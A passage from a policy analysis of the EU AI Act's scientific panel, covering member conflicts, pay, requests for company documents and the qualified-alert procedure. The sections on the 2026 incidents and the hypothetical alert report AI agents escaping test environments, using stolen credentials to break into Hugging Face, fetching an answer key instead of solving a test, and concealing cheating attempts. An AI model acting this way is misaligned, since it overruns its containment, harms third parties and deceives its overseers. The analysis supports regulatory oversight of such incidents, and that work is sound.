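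Shared funding would be more worrying. If one foundation supported a third of the panel, each of those members could declare the grant correctly, and the Commission could find no conflict in any single declaration. The regulation does not require anyone to review the declarations together. Because they are public, outsiders can count how many members a foundation supports, but without amounts they could not tell how much those members depend on it.

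Recusal doesn't work against a shared outlook, because too many members would have to recuse themselves at once. Publishing disagreements would probably help more. Tucker and colleagues argue that a body like the UN panel should make disputes visible, and they criticize it for presenting a smooth consensus and noting only that no member endorsed every point. The Implementing Regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the EU panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but does not mention minority views. The panel could use its rules of procedure to have them published too.

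### Possible safeguards

A cooling-off period would keep people off the panel for some time after they leave a provider. EU law already has a comparable rule for auditors of very large online platforms. Their independence depends partly on which services they supplied to the platform in the previous 12 months, according to NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*. The panel could probably cope with a one-year period. Five years, the period that the declarations cover, would exclude many people with recent experience, and any knowledge the others had would be badly out of date.

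The regulation also sets no cooling-off period, so a member can join an AI company the day after leaving the panel, although the duty of professional secrecy continues. The prospect of such a job could influence a member long before there is an offer to declare.

Divestment, meaning that members sell their shares in AI companies, would take little expertise away from the panel, because a researcher knows just as much after selling. Selling is harder for former employees of private companies, who may need the company's permission or have to wait for a buyer. The Commission's guidance on conflicts does not mention divestment, so the Commission currently refuses candidates, imposes restrictions or relies on candidates to sell by choice.

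Recusal by task is already available and is the least restrictive option, because a member with a tie to one company can still work on other companies' models. It has two weaknesses besides its effect on votes. First, the member who stands aside may be the one who knows the model best. Second, a member who owns shares in a company and stands aside from work on its model can still take part in a decision about its closest competitor.

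Requiring members to state what share of their employer's revenue comes from each provider looks like the best addition to the present rules. It would fill the largest gap, because the Secretariat could then distinguish an organisation that did one small test from one that would close without its main client. Some contracts may forbid employers to reveal the sums, but broad bands, such as under 10% or over half, should be enough to decide on recusals. The requirement would exclude nobody, and it would help the Secretariat judge conflicts of interest among the members whose practical experience the panel needs.

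### The AI Office's standard for external evaluators

The AI Office is already developing similar financial criteria for the external evaluators whom providers engage to test systemic-risk models. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report, which the AI Office published on 21 October.

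The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. To meet both criteria, they should know the relevant field of risk, have the skills to evaluate models for it, and be free of the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants generally welcomed the proposal but had some concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

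The think tank interface had similarly called for an accreditation scheme through which the AI Office would check evaluators' competence, independence and integrity. It also wanted providers to use outside assessors by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified.

None of this applies to the panel. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office excluded both the panel's requirements and those for experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. Those appointed experts must meet the same basic conditions as panel members under the European Commission's *Article 92*. A separate regulation on how the Commission selects them took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by a non-profit that works on AI risk. There are now three sets of rules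 for people who do rather similar work:

| Group | Who engages them | Main independence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | The Commission | No job or contract with a provider that could affect their independence during the term |
| Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission | The Commission, from the panel or elsewhere | The Act's conditions for panel members, with a separate selection procedure |
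| External evaluators | The provider | Freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, which the AI Office plans to score |

The standard for external evaluators is stricter than the panel's in that it covers an organisation's finances and management. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one provider would presumably score badly, but a panel member who worked for that evaluator would meet the literal terms of Article 10. The standard is more lenient in that it allows an evaluator to work for the provider, usually under a contract. A panel member who personally signed the same contract could lose their place.

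The AI Office could still use the scores when it manages the panel's conflicts of interest. If an organisation scored badly for financial independence from a provider, that would be a good reason not to appoint one of its employees as rapporteur on that provider's model.

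## Assigning the panel's work and getting information from AI companies

The AI Office can ask the panel for advice on any of its tasks, and members can also start work themselves, for example on an alert. Members get no pay for work they start themselves, and they may find it harder to obtain a company's documents.

### From a request to a published opinion

Suppose the AI Office wants advice on how to test whether a model can break out of a closed test environment. The panel discussed something similar in autumn 2026. The panel's Secretariat would handle the request. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, the Secretariat supports the panel and monitors whether members carry out the tasks the AI Office requests.

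The Commission then appoints members to the task after consulting the chair. It considers their expertise and availability, any conflicts of interest and any security concerns. It must consult members before appointing them, and they can volunteer. The usual team is a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Members may not delegate their responsibilities, so a professor on the panel could not pass the task to a doctoral student.

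The regulation is inconsistent about who makes these appointments. Article 7 gives the decision to the Commission, in consultation with the chair. The preamble gives it to the chair and the Secretariat, and Article 15 mentions a rapporteur "appointed by the Secretariat". Commission departments run the Secretariat, so the inconsistency matters mainly for the chair's role. Articles take precedence over a preamble, so the chair probably has only a right to be consulted, and the Commission can appoint a rapporteur without the chair's agreement.

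The team may want to hear from people outside the panel, such as companies that already run escape tests. The panel can hold thematic hearings with stakeholders to do this. If at least three members request a hearing, the chair may ask the Secretariat to organise it but can also refuse. Nobody outside the panel has to attend. The Secretariat must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, and the regulation makes no exception here for confidential information, so a company would be unwise to reveal its security arrangements. At hearings, the panel will probably learn more about general practice than about any particular model.

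The panel's rules of procedure must cover how it carries out its tasks and how it votes, including by silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. Members adopt the rules by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the Secretariat and with its agreement. Commission staff can therefore block a rule that the members want, such as a right to publish minority views. The panel and the Secretariat must review the rules at least every two years.

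In early November 2026, the Commission's page on the panel still did not include the text of the rules. Without that text, outsiders cannot tell how long a rapporteur has to finish a task. They also cannot tell whether all the members vote on an ordinary opinion or whether its three authors can issue it in the panel's name.

The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions "without undue delay", unless publication would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation does not define strategic interests. They might reasonably cover a description of how to get around a model's safeguards, but officials could also be tempted to use the exception to withhold an opinion that was awkward for relations with the United States. An unnamed EU official admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, according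 to the AFP report *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

The exception applies only where publication "would entail" disclosing protected information, so if cutting a few paragraphs would prevent that, the Secretariat should presumably publish the rest.

### Pay

Panel members receive no salary. The Commission pays them only when it has appointed them as rapporteur or contributor for a task the AI Office requested. For other panel work, such as attending meetings, they can claim travel expenses and, where the Secretariat considers it appropriate, subsistence costs, both as far as the budget allows. The preamble promises "adequate remuneration" but gives no rates and refers to the Commission's existing rules. It is unclear whether helping a national authority counts as paid work, because the authority makes the request and the AI Office only approves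 it.

Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are therefore not paid for the work. They may have to test a model, write up the evidence and persuade a majority of the panel in their spare time. A university may accept this as part of a professor's public service, but a self-employed researcher would lose income.

A reasonable argument for the rule is that members should not be able to give themselves paid work. But it means that the AI Office pays only for advice it asks for, so members are not paid for unsolicited warnings. A small annual budget for own-initiative work, with a limit on days per member, would have dealt with the concern about self-assigned work while still paying for such warnings.

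### How the panel can ask for a company's documents

Because the panel cannot compel a company to answer, Article 91(3) of the AI Act lets it ask the Commission to send a request for information to a provider of general-purpose AI models and to share the answer. The Implementing Regulation calls this a "request for assistance" and sets out the procedure in Articles 15 to 17:

1. The request must come from a rapporteur with an official appointment to one of the panel's tasks.
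2. At least one third of the members, or 20 out of 60, must authorise the rapporteur to make it.
3. The rapporteur names the team, states the purpose and shows that the request is necessary and proportionate.
4. The AI Office assesses the request, taking into account the protection of trade secrets, and has two weeks from receiving it in complete form.
5. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the provider. If it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must give the panel its reasons.
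6. Before seeing the answer, the rapporteur declares that the team will use the information only for the stated purpose and describes how it will keep the information confidential.
7. The AI Office gives the rapporteur and contributors secure access for a limited time.

The test of necessity is strict. The rapporteur has to show that a refusal "will prevent" the team from doing its task, so it is not enough that the documents would improve the opinion. They must also show that the request does not exceed what the task needs in "amount, scope, granularity and type", which is hard to do without knowing which documents the company has. In the invented example, a rapporteur could plausibly ask one company for the logs of its escape tests, but would struggle to justify asking for the results of all its internal testing.

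The two weeks cover only the AI Office's decision. If officials ask for more details, the request does not count as complete until the rapporteur supplies them. The provider then gets its own deadline, so months could pass before the rapporteur reads any of the information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose and the deadline for a reply, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

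The AI Office can also refuse the panel access to the information after the company has answered, if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. The regulation does not require it to give reasons at that stage, and provides no appeal against a refusal at any stage. However, the AI Office must regularly report to the Board on the panel's requests and its own decisions, so the member states would find out if it kept refusing.

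The requirement for an appointed rapporteur is a particular problem for alerts. Members can start preparing an alert whenever they like, but they cannot appoint their own rapporteur. The Commission may appoint one, since alerts are among the panel's tasks, but members would have to tell it what they were working on, and it could decline. In practice, they may have to base an alert on public evidence and their own tests. Lacking the companies' documents matters less for an alert, because an alert is meant to make the AI Office consider using its own powers to get them.

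Twenty members can authorise a request for information, but only three people can read the company's reply. If those three found something alarming, they would have to persuade the other members to vote for an alert without showing them the documents. The restriction is reasonable for material that would help a thief or a competitor, and companies would probably resist requests more if sixty people could read their replies. It is harder to justify for an ordinary test report, because every member has signed a declaration of confidentiality. The regulation could have allowed the rapporteur to give the other members a summary, but it does not mention one.

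### The incidents and the special meeting

The panel's first urgent matter was handled less formally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which can carry out long series of actions on their own, had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The best-known target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 31 July, Commission officials said that both companies had briefed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally, which it gained the power to do two days later.

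The Commission had acknowledged by September that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, held a special meeting with the panel. According to the Commission, the meeting covered the loss-of-control incidents and technical developments in monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement (in which AI systems help to build better AI systems). Both topics are relevant to the incidents, because a company that cannot follow what its agents are doing may notice an escape late, and a company that uses its models for its own research may run its most capable ones internally long before it sells them.

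In her opening remarks, Virkkunen mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The problem therefore extended beyond the two companies that later received questions about it. The Commission has described what the meeting covered but not what members advised.

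### Two rounds of questions

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic twice in the second half of 2026, and some press reports mix the two rounds together. The main dates are:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 29 August | The AI Office sends its first, general requests for information |
| 9 October | The panel holds its special meeting |
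| 14 October | Euronews reports an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends both companies questions about the incidents |
| 23 November | The panel holds its second regular meeting |

Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the exact day may be wrong. Some covered how providers secure their models, allow outside experts to evaluate them and monitor them after release, while others covered copyright and training data. Mondaq says more than 30 companies received the requests on copyright and training data, but AFP counts just over 30 requests on all subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP report from 6 October.

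Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) summarises a Euronews report of 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which her own outlet had not verified. According to her summary, the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The companies had reportedly handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

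Euronews was most likely describing the August requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin the same day that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of those requests. Five days earlier, she had told the panel that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. A company could hardly answer that fully in the autumn of 2026 without mentioning the incidents. The AI Office may also have sent a separate, unannounced letter, but Virkkunen later described only two rounds of requests.

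On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent a second round of questions, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told four journalists about it in Lisbon the following week, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the companies had answered the general requests, sent about ten weeks earlier, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. The incident reports had not given the Commission a full picture, she said, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

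Virkkunen also said that the Commission always requested information first and could then open investigations. "Investigating" was therefore a rather strong word for what the Commission was doing in October.

The European Commission says that, after the special meeting, the panel supplied questions for the second round of requests, which the AI Office sent to the two companies about the incidents. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Punto Informatico also credits the panel's advice for the requests on security, evaluation and monitoring, but this is unlikely because the AI Office sent those about six weeks before the special meeting.

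### Why this was not an Article 91(3) request

Under Article 91(3), the panel asks for information that it needs for its own work. In November, however, the AI Office used questions from the panel in a request of its own. The Commission's account mentions no rapporteur, no authorisation by 20 members and no access for members to the answers, so the panel's help was almost certainly informal.

This let the AI Office send the questions four weeks after the special meeting, without any member having to prove that each document was necessary for a task. It also let the panel influence an enforcement action before members had settled the scope of their regular work.

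But the AI Office could choose which of the panel's questions to send, without giving reasons for leaving any out, and it did not have to report the panel's suggestions to the Board. The Implementing Regulation gave the members who suggested questions no right to read the replies. The AI Office may well want to show them some, since it will need specialists to judge whether a company's new safeguards are effective. If it doesn't, a formal request might not get them access. Articles 15 to 17 provide for access to information that the Commission obtains at the panel's request, but it is unclear whether they cover documents that the AI Office already holds.

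### The autumn meetings and the panel's agenda

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described the panel's role to the Board on 18 November, at a meeting where the member states also discussed AI incidents and the automation of AI research. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* calls him the panel's chair, which suggests that he had been formally appointed by then.

On 23 November the panel met in Brussels, with some members online. It was the first time that members had met in person. In the morning, the AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions and about the priorities on which it needed scientific advice. It also invited them to propose topics for future work. In the afternoon, according to the European Commission, they discussed the scope of the panel's initial work in five areas:

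- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

These areas match the call for applications fairly closely. The Commission also recruited experts in measuring training compute and in providers' own security, but neither field has its own area. Security may come under cyber risk, but compute fits none of the five areas well, even though it is the Act's criterion for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission may think it needs less help with compute, or it may plan to ask for help later.

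If members want the panel to take up a topic of their own, the AI Office wants to discuss it with them first. Members do not need its permission to start a task. But if the AI Office adopts a topic and requests work on it, the Commission can pay the people who do that work, so these discussions are partly about what the Commission will pay for.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The November questions were about models that had escaped during tests, and it is disputed whether the AI Act applies to models at that stage. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The testing organisation Apollo Research quotes this provision in an analysis of AI that companies use internally.

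The lawyers object that the exclusion still applies after an escape, because the agents escaped during tests and a company does not place a model on the market by losing control of it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market. He saw no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models that are still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, also argue that the rules do not cover testing, and they say this gap leaves Europeans "unprotected".

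The Commission disagrees, but its representatives have explained its position in different ways. In September, it told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. In October, an official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened in the Hugging Face case, according to Punto Informatico. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the internal market, The New Indian Express reported.

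Regnier and the unnamed official both say the Act applies only if there is an effect in the EU. The September statement does not include this condition, so under it a company would have to manage risks during training even if nothing ever escaped. One way to reconcile the statements is to suppose that a company has duties from the start for any model it later releases, and that the Commission steps in before release only if something goes wrong. The official's remark about not applying the rules during testing is still hard to square with this reading.

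The wording of Article 2(8) gives little support to the idea that an escape triggers the Act. The exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and an escape is neither. The idea is still attractive, because a company whose agent breaks into somebody else's systems is no longer running a private experiment.

The Commission has better arguments, but they depend on the facts. If a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, the test did not come before the model's release, so the exclusion should not apply. This may not settle the Hugging Face case because, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report found that a research model used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

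A model may also fall under the Act without ever going on sale. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On that reading, it would matter whether OpenAI's staff were already using the research model in their work or only testing it, and how that use was connected to the EU, for instance through staff based there. Andrš likewise argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it.

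Even if the Commission lost this argument, its questions might still be lawful. OpenAI and Anthropic offer other models in the EU and have to show that they manage the risks of those models, and how a company contains its agents during tests is relevant evidence. A rapporteur who made an Article 91(3) request could make the same argument, because the request goes to a provider, and a company with one model on the EU market is a provider. A fine or an order over a model that the company had never released would be harder to justify. According to Punto Informatico, the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal battles with the companies.

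Taking a dangerous model off the EU market achieves little if the company never sold it there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could simply say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. He wanted regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company had fixed the problem.

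## Issuing a qualified alert

The AI Office could have ignored the questions that panel members supplied for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they had no formal status. A qualified alert is harder to ignore because, once 31 of the 60 members have voted for one and the Office has a complete text, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers over the company. If it decides not to, the rules require very little of it.

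### The two grounds

Under Article 90(1) of the AI Act, the panel can send an alert where it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a systemic-risk model.

The Act does not define "concrete" or "identifiable". On an ordinary reading, the panel has to name a model, a particular kind of harm and a way in which the model could cause it. A warning that a named model can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in making a pathogen would qualify, but a warning that advanced AI might one day escape human control would not, even if all sixty members agreed with it. "Union level" seems to rule out purely local problems, though these are rare when anyone in the EU can use the model online.

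An alert based on Article 51 does not have to mention any harm. It could concern a model that the provider should have notified the Commission about, or one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that is as capable as models above that threshold. For example, a member might run public benchmarks on an unclassified model and find that it does as well as several classified ones. The Commission would then have to consider designating the model.

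The panel would do well to cite both grounds for an alert when a dangerous model has not yet been classified as posing systemic risk. Article 90 lets the panel warn of a concrete risk from any general-purpose AI model, but Article 92 lets the AI Office test for systemic risks only in models that already have that classification. The Office can test other models only to check the provider's compliance with the Act, and only when the provider's documents are not enough to settle the question. If an alert cites only the risk, the Office might therefore request documents and go no further.

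Both grounds also apply only to general-purpose AI models, which excludes some specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a protein-design model that might make it easier to develop biological weapons. The paper finds that classifying ESM3 as a systemic-risk model does not currently seem possible, because the Act is ambiguous and the Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, so the panel could argue in an alert that they are wrong. However, the AI Office would then have to judge a challenge to the Commission's own guidelines, and would probably close the alert.

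### What "reason to suspect" requires

"Reason to suspect", the standard for issuing an alert, must require less than the "serious and substantiated concern" in Article 93. An evaluation must raise that concern before the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. An alert comes earlier and can lead to an investigation, so it would make no sense to demand proof that only an investigation could provide.

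A qualified alert still requires more than a hunch. The panel has to describe the relevant facts and explain why they justify the alert, so an official who disagrees with the conclusion should at least be able to follow the argument. At a United Nations event in September, panel member Yoshua Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree, according to Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. An alert could contain both, provided it labels them clearly. For example, the panel could report as fact that a model stole a password during a test, and as extrapolation that its successor might steal one from a hospital.

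The panel can issue a qualified alert without claiming that anyone has broken the law. A provider might comply with every duty and still have a dangerous model on the market, for instance because somebody has just published a way around the model's safeguards.

### From a draft to a decision

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation sets out most of the procedure in Articles 18 and 19:

1. One or more members decide to prepare an alert. They need no permission, and they can start at any time.
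2. They collect evidence and write a draft. They can ask for a hearing with outsiders, but its published record could warn the company.
3. The draft must give a point of contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the reasons for the alert. Members can add anything else they consider relevant, including information they have gathered themselves.
4. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for it.
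5. The panel sends the alert and its evidence to the AI Office through a secure interface.
6. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
7. If the AI Office wants to act, it first informs the Board and then uses its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If not, it closes the alert.
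8. If it acts, the Secretariat consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures.

An alert needs the support of a majority of all the panel's members, so absences for illness or holidays make it harder to pass, just as recusals do. If only 40 members vote, 78% of them must support the alert. The panel can add details in its rules of procedure, but it cannot lower the threshold.

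Those rules can also allow votes by silence procedure, but an alert probably could not pass this way. Article 18 requires a majority decision, and a company could reasonably object that members who did not reply had not made one.

The available measures range from requesting information to taking a model off the market. The AI Office would almost certainly start with a request, and Mondaq says the Office may then conduct its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient. The maximum fine is €15 million if that is more than 3% of the provider's turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

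The two weeks cover only the decision to start. If a case reaches proceedings over a fine, the company can see the file and comment in writing on the preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the rules in force since August 2026. An alert may therefore get a quick response but take many months to change anything.

### Gaps in the procedure

Members who write an alert on their own initiative are unpaid and probably cannot request a company's documents, because they have no appointed rapporteur. The Implementing Regulation guarantees them a rapporteur only after the AI Office has decided to act, when they have already had to make their case without the documents.

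This becomes a bigger problem when the AI Office asks for more information, such as how a company isolated a model during a test. If only the company knows, the members cannot answer and the two weeks do not start. The regulation does not limit how many questions the AI Office may ask or require that members be able to answer them. A sensible reading is that the AI Office can ask only for what the panel has or could reasonably get, but the text does not state this limit. A reply that the members do not know, and are sending the alert for that reason, ought to count as an answer.

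It is also unclear who should answer the AI Office's questions about an alert. Article 19 lets the Office put them to "the requesting member of the scientific panel", although an alert comes from the panel as a whole. The same phrase appears in Article 16, on requests for company documents, where it fits better, so the drafters may have copied it from there. The interface must allow the panel to correct, modify or withdraw an alert, but the regulation specifies the majority needed only for issuing one. If an alert's author could withdraw it alone, one person could undo a decision by 31. The panel should settle this in its rules of procedure.

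The AI Office has no express duty to give reasons when it closes an alert, though it must give them when it refuses to request a company's documents for the panel or turns down a national authority's request for help. This difference is hard to defend, since an alert needs more votes than a request for documents and may concern something more urgent. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and one could argue that this duty covers the decision to close an alert. But the panel is an advisory body whose own rights are not at stake, so it might struggle to enforce the duty in court.

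Member states may not hear about a closed alert either. The AI Office must inform the Board before it acts on an alert, and must regularly report to the Board on the panel's requests for company documents. Neither duty clearly covers an alert that the Office closes without acting.

The Secretariat probably has to publish alerts, with trade secrets removed, though this is arguable. It must publish "opinions or recommendations" that the panel provides in its tasks under Article 68(3). Those tasks include issuing alerts, and a reasoned warning is an opinion in the ordinary sense. But the publication duty does not mention alerts, which the regulation names elsewhere, and the provision on hearings refers to tasks under "Article 68(3) and 90" as if they were separate. The requirement to publish "without undue delay" should still allow the Secretariat to wait until the AI Office has decided.

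Article 90 allows the Commission to use its powers after an alert but does not require it to. Some discretion is reasonable, because the AI Office has limited staff and may already be investigating. But requiring the Commission to explain its decision would have preserved that discretion and let the panel learn whether its alert was wrong, too late or inconvenient to act on.

### A hypothetical alert after the OpenAI incident

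In this hypothetical example, three members start an alert in August 2026 about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Plenty of evidence was public by then. In late July, *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, described two OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. Instead of solving the task there, the models had worked out that an answer key was available on Hugging Face. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* reports that technical details presented at the Black Hat security conference in early August showed a collective of model instances sharing ways to break in.

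In September, Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported that OpenAI had identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed pre-release model, and that the models had used stolen or compromised credentials to get into Hugging Face. The example assumes that the members knew this when they wrote their draft.

The concrete-risk ground fits best. The alert could name GPT-5.6 Sol, a victim and a method of attack. On the EU dimension, Punto Informatico mentions European websites among the targets of the escaped agents, and a Commission official told the press that the Hugging Face case had affected the EU market. The Article 51 ground would add little for GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already in the systemic-risk class. It might suit the unnamed model better, but outsiders would have known very little about that model's training or capabilities.

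With reasonably quick work at each step, the dates might have looked like this:

| Date in 2026 | Hypothetical step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Three members start a draft | They are unpaid, and many colleagues are on holiday |
| 24 August | They send the draft to the whole panel | Members disagree about whether the Act covers a model under test |
| 31 August | 34 members vote in favour, and the panel sends the alert | Absences and recusals leave it short of 31 votes |
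| 11 September | The AI Office asks how OpenAI had isolated the models | Only OpenAI knows the full answer |
| 25 September | The members send what they have, and the AI Office accepts the alert as complete | The AI Office asks another question |
| 9 October | The two weeks run out | The AI Office closes the alert |

Without the question on 11 September, the two weeks would have ended on 14 September. The Board was due to get a technical briefing on recent AI incidents on 17 September, according to a draft agenda described in Reporter.gr's *Βρυξέλλες*. But the AI Office does not need to wait for a meeting, since the law only requires it to inform the Board before acting.

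The delay in September would have let the members use new evidence. On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the incident. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief found that the agents had gained unauthorised internet and administrator access and concealed attempts to cheat, and that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, so the AI Office might not have treated the brief as fully independent confirmation of an alert he had voted for.

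The legal dispute over testing could have stopped the alert at almost any stage. Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because testing before a model goes on the market is exempt. The same objection would apply to an alert about the unnamed model. An alert about GPT-5.6 Sol would be less open to this objection if OpenAI already offered the model in the EU, because the panel could say it was warning about a product on the market and using the test only as evidence.

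Duplication is the more likely reason for the AI Office to close such an alert. The Office sent general requests for information around 29 August, some of them about security, so it could have told the members that it was already looking into the matter. To avoid this, the members would have had to ask for something the general requests did not cover, such as a full list of incidents showing which had happened in Europe.

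The AI Office did ask OpenAI and Anthropic for exactly that on 6 November. It also asked which models had behaved this way, ECO reported. If an alert had gone smoothly, a decision would have been due by 14 September, almost eight weeks earlier. One round of questions would have reduced that lead to four weeks. The extra time would have been useful while companies were still finding out what their agents had done, but it would not have changed the case much.

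### False alarms and missed warnings

Members who are unsure about a risk have to weigh the chance that an alert would be mistaken against the harm people may suffer if nobody investigates. A mistaken alert wastes the AI Office's time, puts the company to some expense and damages the members' credibility.

Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is correct, *L* the harm the alert would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm a false alarm would cause. Sending the alert is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If the alert would prevent 20 times as much harm as a false alarm would cause, members should send it once they think there is about a 5% chance that they are right.

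But *L* includes only the harm that the alert would prevent. Suppose the AI Office would act on such an alert only one time in ten, or would have acted anyway nine times in ten. Then *L* falls from 20 times *C* to twice *C*, and the members need to be at least 33% sure. They should therefore be quickest to send alerts about things the AI Office has not noticed. An alert about an incident that has been front-page news for a month is much less useful, even when the evidence is excellent.

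Each false alarm may also make the next alert less persuasive. At the UN event, Bengio said the trouble with shouting loudly was that others could do the same, and he called for a rational discussion that included the uncertainty. He was talking about public warnings, but the point also applies to formal alerts. If the panel sent an alert every month, the AI Office would soon close them routinely.

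Keeping an alert confidential until the AI Office has decided reduces the harm of a false alarm, because it spares the company bad headlines over a mistaken suspicion. Permanent secrecy would be worse, because nobody outside could tell whether the panel raised too many alarms or the AI Office ignored good ones.

### Whether a smaller group should be able to send an alert

The Commission justifies the majority rule by citing an alert's "relevance and possible implications" for a provider. Majority support also makes an alert harder for a company to dismiss as the pet concern of a few researchers, and more embarrassing for the AI Office to close.

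The rule suits broad questions better than specialised ones. The Commission recruited members in eight fields, and perhaps only a handful could judge evidence that someone had stolen a model's weights. They would still need 31 votes, mostly from members who would have to rely on their judgement. Cautious members may abstain on a subject they do not know, which under this rule has the same effect as voting against.

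It is odd that an alert needs the support of more members than a request for company documents, which needs only 20. After a request, the company may have to hand over sensitive material, while an alert obliges the AI Office to make a decision but does not in itself oblige the company to do anything. The AI Office has control in both cases, since it must approve a request for documents and decides what happens after an alert.

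The main argument against a lower threshold is that 20 people with the same outlook could send repeated alerts. The panel recruits from a small field, so shared training and funding make this a real risk. But 20 members is not a small group, and the AI Office could close weak alerts within two weeks.

The best arrangement would probably have two levels. Twenty members could send a confidential warning that the AI Office would have to answer with reasons, while a full qualified alert would still need 31. Members can already raise a concern informally, as they did in October, but the AI Office does not have to reply. The Commission could make the change without amending the AI Act, because Article 90 sets no voting threshold. The Implementing Regulation's opening article refers to arrangements for "the scientific panel and its members" to issue alerts, which suggests the drafters were not thinking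 only of the panel acting as a whole.

### Other ways to trigger an investigation

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies three channels through which authorities learn of breaches or serious risks under the AI Act: information that companies have to provide, alerts from outside, and the authorities' own investigations. For general-purpose AI models, the main triggers compare as follows:

| Trigger | Who uses it | What it involves | What the AI Office must do |
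|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A majority of the panel's members | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Decide within two weeks of a complete alert |
| The Commission's own initiative | The Commission, through the AI Office | Its own monitoring | Nothing until it chooses to act |
| Complaint under Article 89 | A company that builds on somebody else's model | Facts and reasons showing that the model's provider broke the Act | No deadline in the Act |
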